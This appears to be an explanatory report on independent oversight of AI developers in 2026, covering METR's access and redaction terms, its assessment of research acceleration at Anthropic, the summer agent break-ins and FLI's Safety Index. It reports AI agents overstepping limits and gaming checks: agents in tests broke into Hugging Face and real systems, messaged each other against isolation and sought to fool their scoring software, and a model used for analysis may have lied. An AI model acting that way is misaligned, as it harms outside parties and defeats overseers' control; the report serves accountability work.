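| METR's review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, published October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part | METR stated that Anthropic made none |
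| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, August 12 to October 29 | Internal data and documents, and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Approval before publication | – |
| Anthropic's second tier | More internal information | Redaction, but no approval | Evaluators may challenge redactions publicly |
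| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto | Evaluators may challenge redactions publicly |

How much a company redacts from a report is a poor measure of its secrecy. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, over which it held a veto, but it redacted most of the important evidence from the assessment of its research. The October reviewers had seen much less that Anthropic might want to hide, because they had worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight.

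A veto can influence a report even if it is never used, just as the option to leave METR's four-company pilot could. The October reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. Omissions from the OpenAI pilot's summary are harder to interpret than those from the four-company report, where METR could at least state that it had noted every important redaction.

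Anthropic and OpenAI bargained hard over these terms. Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence." Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, a better term than METR and Redwood had in the summer.

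Both companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR's team at Anthropic already works apart from the rest of METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. These precautions are reasonable, but they make even-handed reporting across rivals harder, because if no evaluator may look inside both companies, none can say from direct knowledge whether both were judged by the same standard.

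### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this speeds up research enough, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. On November 5, METR published two documents on how far this had gone at Anthropic: a review of the company's risk argument and a separate assessment based on internal data.

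In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

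Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

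METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold the company had set as an early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative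 to the public than "less than two."

Anthropic's public statement may have been defensible, but someone who read only that statement would have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own figures implied. METR could correct that impression only because its access had let it read both versions.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

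Some of the remaining evidence is relatively weak. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average, in interviews and informal polls, that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR cautioned that such reports are hard to interpret, and the overall pace of progress had only about doubled.

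The missing evidence would not necessarily make METR's case stronger, even though Anthropic said it was withholding the causes of its acceleration. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about what the evidence showed. Readers have good reason to believe that METR saw more than it could publish, but that doesn't mean the full version would have persuaded them.

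In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

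The assessment also had an unavoidable gap, because METR did this work only at Anthropic. Much of the acceleration shows up in models that Anthropic has not released, so OpenAI or Google could be accelerating just as quickly without it appearing in the public data.

### Whether disagreeing with Anthropic helped METR

If skeptics expect METR to be lenient because it depends on Anthropic for access, each public disagreement with Anthropic should make METR more credible to them, much as a surprising endorsement makes a newspaper more credible.

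Some disagreements are better evidence of an evaluator's independence than others. In May, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey whose sample was too small, whose questions were too coarse and whose framing could affect the answers. A company gains little from hearing that its safety argument is poor, so an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have been gentler. The November finding is more ambiguous, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its AI had helped to double its rate of progress might have appealed to investors. Amodei had also been warning about this kind of acceleration. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold was more awkward for the company, because it called a public safety claim into question.

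Readers might instead suspect METR of exaggerating danger, since its main work is studying dangerous AI. They would expect METR to report rapid acceleration, so the fact that its report contradicts Anthropic would not reassure them. METR's agreement that the risk from the July models was low should carry more weight with these readers. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which should also carry more weight with them.

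Some evidence suggests that people believed the assessment. According to thezvi, it led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner, though he changed his own view only slightly because he had already expected much the same. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* described METR as an independent monitoring group and presented its main estimate with little skepticism. But nobody has compared readers who knew about METR's disagreements with readers who didn't, and the people most interested in the subject were often already worried.

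METR's access probably did more to persuade readers than its disagreement with Anthropic. Thezvi's account emphasizes the internal models and data that METR had seen, and he quotes another commentator's point that the acceleration is visible only in the unreleased models. A critic without access could have contradicted Anthropic just as firmly, but readers would have had much less reason to change their minds. The disagreement may have been useful mainly as a sign that access had not compromised METR's judgment.

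### Money and staff

METR is funded by donations. It also accepts free use of developers' models, which is a weaker financial tie than a fee. But only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's unreleased models, whereas an evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another.

Accenture has a more conventional arrangement, in which Anthropic is paying it to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. No nonprofit evaluator is likely to match that, so if developers remain free to choose their evaluators, much of the growth in evaluation could come from firms that depend on them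 for income.

METR's teams are small. Its assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and produced a full report of about 100 pages. Six METR employees now have the higher level of access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in whatever it had no time to read.

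Krell is probably right that six people can't examine everything, but they may still be able to answer a well-chosen question. At the rate of the November assessment, METR could measure research acceleration at four companies with about two person-years of work. Getting permission from the other three companies would probably be harder than finding the staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where the problems are. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

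The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reasons a pretext and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR.

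OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it cited a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings. It did not explain what the breach was. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers, but these outsiders were judging largely by OpenAI's reputation and had not seen the company's evidence.

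Without that evidence, outsiders cannot settle which account is right, but either one creates a problem for evaluators. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for cooperating with an audit it had authorized. If OpenAI is right, its employees still don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, and some will avoid talking to evaluators to be safe. Evaluators could then learn much less, even under the same contract. The loss would be hard to detect, because a report based on guarded interviews might just list fewer failures.

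OpenAI maintained relations with METR that month. On October 22, METR and Redwood published their summary of the summer pilot, in which they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this, and spoke of future collaborations with METR. On October 9, it had also announced that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. Those contracts will be more informative if they protect conversations as well as documents. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

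### Verification or public evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The levels describe the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company, so a developer could have a high level of assurance and a bad result.

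Labeling each audit with its level would make comparisons between rivals less misleading. Two developers might each receive a report with no serious findings, one after a three-week visit and the other after a year of monitoring designed to catch deception. Readers who knew the level of each audit would trust the second report more.

By this description, the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the bottom of the scale than to the top. Both had fixed end dates. At Anthropic, company staff collected and analyzed much of the data that METR used, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. There is no sign that Anthropic misled METR, but METR would have struggled to detect a determined attempt to do so. Employee-like access might eventually support continuous checking, although six people with no access to model architecture would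 still have to accept a good deal without verifying it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature. In her view, an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false, and companies' statements about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for that. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. She therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

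She expects three benefits. Developers could copy one another's safety methods in detail, which is hard to do through private channels. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. This last benefit directly affects credibility, because readers who can examine an evaluator's evidence have less need to guess its motives.

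Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality. They argue that public transparency alone can't be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details secret and outsiders may need expert help to interpret them. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and her own team published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. They therefore disagree mainly about whether transparency or confidentiality should come first, and about how much readers should have to take an auditor's word.

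METR's November assessment shows how difficult Cotra's standard is to meet. Six weeks after her essay appeared, her own organization published conclusions whose best evidence the public couldn't see. McCandlish's defense of the redactions also exposes a weakness in Cotra's argument for publishing evidence, which is stronger for safeguards than for research methods. Sharing a good method for monitoring agents makes the whole industry safer, but sharing the reasons for one company's rapid progress could speed up every company.

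Where evidence must stay secret, someone other than METR could examine it. A second evaluator with the same access could recheck METR's findings, or Congress could subpoena the full report, as thezvi has suggested. Either would test METR's judgment without giving Anthropic's rivals the details, though only the second evaluator would need Anthropic's consent.

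## Reports on the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems without permission. All four companies in METR's spring report had then had real incidents, which gave outside investigators a chance to show what they could add to the companies' own accounts.

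Most of the cases came from tests by Irregular, a startup that developers hire to assess how well their models can hack. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the four developers in late July and that they then disclosed separately, with Google last. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) covers further cases that emerged on August 4, including some from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

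| Whose agents | Who disclosed it, and when | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (attack on Hugging Face) | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | METR and Redwood Research, August 26 |
| Anthropic (Irregular's tests) | Anthropic, July 30 | METR still investigating in October |
| OpenAI (Irregular's tests) | OpenAI, August 4 | None reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's tests) | AISI, August 4 | METR review planned |
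| Meta (Irregular's tests) | Meta, early August | None reported |
| Google (Irregular's tests) | Google, mid-September | None reported |

No monitor examined all four developers, and METR's investigation with Redwood appears to be the only one of these outside checks with published findings. The public therefore learned mostly from the developers themselves and the bodies that ran their tests that all four had failed.

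### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited the investigators and agreed terms with them on July 29, about a week after disclosing its part in the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, the last in mid-August. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the software that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that software worked. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were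 kept on a short leash* called the investigation the most comprehensive account of the incident so far.

The terms limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators answered that it had, because agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

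METR had earlier called for much broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training had caused the misbehavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. OpenAI's terms excluded all three questions, along with the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the breach. Each exclusion may have had a good reason, but together they favored OpenAI, because the investigators could report a flaw in the test but not flaws in the company's training or safeguards.

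OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told reporters that this later compromise was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His criticism has some credibility because one of his staff had worked on the investigation, which gave him a reason to praise it.

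On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. After they noted in a draft that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

The investigators then checked the larger set by picking 100 random messages the agents had exchanged and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. The check is fairly strong, because if missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include none of theirs less than 1% of the time. But it could not reveal activity missing from both the messages and the transcripts, and OpenAI had supplied both.

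Most of the transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made errors they were slow to notice, that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they might not have caught it lying. A reader who distrusts OpenAI would have to rely on the company's records and, in part, on its model to accept the conclusions.

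The publication terms were better than those of the separate pilot that OpenAI ran during the same weeks. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They stated that it had not. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private report had more than 100. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

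### Counting the UK institute's 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a failure in the institute's own testing. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and found that agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI stopped the test within about an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

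AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic's model looks more than eight times as bad by number of actions. The actions occurred in ten runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
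| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AISI happened to test the two models about equally often, so Mythos 5 still looks about seven times as bad as Sol per run. But readers couldn't have known that from the counts alone. If 70 of the 78 runs had used Mythos 5 and only 8 had used Sol, the counts of 17 and 2 would have meant 0.24 and 0.25 actions per run, which are almost the same rate.

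A fair comparison needs more than the number of runs. If the runs had been independent, a gap at least as large as the one between nine in 43 and one in 35 would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. If more of those runs used Mythos 5, the comparison would be unfair to Anthropic.

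Comparing different tests is harder still. Anthropic's first search of its own records found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). AISI's rate for Mythos 5 was about 5,000 times as high, presumably because the models, tasks and conditions were so different. Raw counts can reverse the ranking. Mythos 5 did much worse than Sol in AISI's test, but about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, compared with the six Claude runs that Anthropic found. AISI sensibly did not rank the developers, and it cautioned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions.

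### When a monitor reports its own failure

AISI admitted that it had deliberately let the agents use the open internet, had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. An admission like this should make readers more confident in a monitor's honesty but less confident in its competence.

When a monitor discloses its own failure, readers should raise their opinion of its honesty more if it could have kept quiet. Suppose a reader thinks a monitor is equally likely to be candid or defensive, and that a candid monitor always discloses its failures. If a defensive monitor would disclose an easily hidden failure only 20% of the time, a disclosure raises the probability that the monitor is candid from 50% to 83% (1 divided by 1.2). If outsiders know so much that even a defensive monitor would disclose 80% of the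 time, the probability rises only to 56% (1 divided by 1.8).

AISI's position was closer to the second. Someone had already challenged the agent's code in public, and AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the code, to remove what the agent had left behind. It also contacted other people and organizations that the agents had affected. Any of them could have told a journalist. Still, AISI published within a week and gave far more detail than it needed to, including the number of runs, which readers need to interpret its counts.

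METR had more freedom to stay silent about its own security problems. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believed they had reached no sensitive information. METR risked little by admitting such minor incidents, so the disclosure is only modest evidence that it would admit something worse. METR also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations.

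AISI's failure also affects how much weight its findings deserve. AISI concedes that its mistakes in setting up the test may have made the agents' misbehavior more likely. It also described the misbehavior, rather generously to itself, as exactly the kind it exists to uncover, although the test was not looking for it and general security monitoring caught it afterward. An outside review would help. AISI said it intended to work with METR on one, but METR does not appear to have published any findings.

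### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular knew about the same kind of failure at four competing developers, so it was better placed than METR or AISI to tell the public how widespread the problem was. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes it as a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees and roughly $80 million in venture capital. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that Irregular had made an error in the tests, which gave models internet access. He added that the models had made the problem worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

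One contractor's error exposed all four developers, which suggests that none of them had adequately checked the contractor's work. Because the incidents share a cause, they are not independent evidence of how careful each company is. A developer that used a different contractor might have had no incident to report even if its models were just as dangerous.

Irregular told the developers promptly but was much less open with the public. In early August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers with the problem. A spokesperson said an investigation was under way and declined to give details. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Its August 14 postmortem did not give the total number of incidents, and computer scientist Alan Woodward, quoted by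 Blaze Media, thought it was heavy on "marketing spin."

For about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, anyone comparing the developers would have counted Google among the unaffected. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and a company that breaks a client's confidence can expect to lose business. But a monitor free to publish could have named all four developers at the end of July. Anthropic, the first to come forward about Irregular's tests, would then have been less likely to look unusually careless.

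### What governments did and what they cited

Much of the political activity that followed these incidents began before any outside report appeared, so the audits did not prompt it. Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, describes a bill from six House members of both parties that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. The lawmakers proposed the bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure, before AISI or METR had published anything on the incidents. They had probably started writing it before the disclosure, in which case the break-in affected its timing more than its content.

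About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell also cited it when she called for the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models, according to a Senate Commerce Committee statement.

METR's findings were prominent at the Senate hearing on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that METR's Chris Painter told senators how many agents had communicated and how many had joined the attack, and explained that the break-in was an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear, so the senators heard about his company's incident from outsiders. The hearing drew on both OpenAI's disclosure and the outside report, which gave senators a detailed account of what had happened. There is little sign that the report changed what they wanted to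 do about it.

The evidence of influence is weaker for the other federal actions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions METR's investigation, the companies' disclosures and the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, but does not attribute the Accord to the investigation or the disclosures. According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable at the hearing the next day, because companies could stop being morally bound.

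The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an inquiry into the whole industry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, published by Axios in September, reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, no report on that incident could have prompted it. None of these accounts connects the audit laws in Illinois and California with the outside reports or the companies' disclosures.

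In November, Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds were still citing company disclosures as evidence when they wrote to the head of a White House task force about AI-enabled cyberattacks. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) lists several incidents they cited, including one that the Canadian developer Cohere had reported from its own testing of a Chinese model. The list includes neither METR's investigation nor AISI's report.

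The best-documented effect of any disclosure was on a rival, Anthropic. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic audited its security tests after OpenAI's announcement and only then discovered break-ins dating back to April. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the reporters that Anthropic had found the hacks "because they started looking for them." AISI's report also had a clear effect, mainly on AISI itself, which announced tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of its tests, and checks that agents could complete each task by the intended route.

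### An investigator with legal powers

Critics of METR's investigation object that outsiders saw only what OpenAI allowed them to see. METR obtained more evidence by asking for it, but it could not extend the dates the investigation covered or add questions about OpenAI's safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that AI companies have no special excuse for limiting access. She pointed out, The Indian Express reports, that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about their intellectual property.

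One alternative is an investigator with legal powers, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. The investigator's involvement could become compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that the government itself must examine systemic failures, with a view to regulation.

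Such a body could have chosen its own dates and covered the period after July 13. It would not have had to worry, as METR did, about whether a harsh report would cost it future invitations. It could also have demanded Irregular's records and reported on all four developers together. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because under the present system companies report such incidents voluntarily.

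Legal powers would leave some problems unsolved. METR's investigators struggled to analyze the evidence they already had, and compelling OpenAI to hand over more would have made this analysis harder unless they also had more time and staff. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. AISI's accident shows that a government body can make serious technical mistakes, so an official investigator would need outside review too. It would still have to decide how much of a company's confidential information to publish.

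Congress would also have to decide whether the investigator's findings could be used against a company in court. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. That protection is in some tension with Senator Josh Hawley's preference for product liability, but aviation has both because people who sue an airline can gather their own evidence. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit," but if it goes far enough, the court could order the company to produce records that METR never saw.

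## Public grades: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades AI developers mainly on public documents, so it needs neither their invitation nor legal powers, and a company that refuses to cooperate still gets a grade. FLI ranks the companies about twice a year, whereas METR avoided comparing them in its industry report. FLI hopes that making companies' safety practices easy to compare will offset the commercial incentive to neglect them, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

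### How FLI grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out on July 7. The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Best grade, Summer 2026 |
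|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger safeguards | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
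| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B (Anthropic) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model | B+ (Anthropic) |

FLI's staff gathered evidence until June 3 and aimed to search the same way for every company. They drew mostly on the companies' own policies, system cards and research papers, but also used benchmark results and news reports. FLI also emailed all nine companies a survey of 35 questions about matters that developers seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators, and five answered.

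Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Every domain counts equally, so the four indicators in Existential Safety affect the overall grade as much as the ten in Information Sharing.

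FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell whether a company has poor safeguards or has merely said little about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

### Scores since 2024

FLI published its first index in December 2024, when it graded six companies. The table shows the overall scores in all four editions.

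| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
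| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic has come first every time, and no company has scored above a C+. Most news stories report the letter grades, which can make small differences look large. FLI seems to award a letter only when a company's score reaches that letter's full value on the scale, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026 by losing 0.03 points. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. FLI also reports OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

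### Whether the grades follow conduct

The largest changes in rank in Summer 2026 were Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise is weak evidence that Meta improved, because it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. In Winter 2025 only 0.19 points separated the fourth company from the eighth, and the scores of the two companies just above Meta, xAI and Z.ai, then fell.

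Still, only Meta's score improved. Comparing the domain grades with those in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows which domains account for the changes in scores.

| Domain | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
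| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Meta improved in four domains that depend heavily on what a company publishes or tells FLI, but it got worse in Current Harms, which FLI designed to cover safety outcomes instead of commitments and processes. Some of Meta's gains reflect changes in conduct, since it ran more internal and external tests of its models than before. Its decline in Current Harms isn't clear evidence of worse conduct, because FLI had just added two indicators to that domain, on safety incidents and military use. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million against the company.

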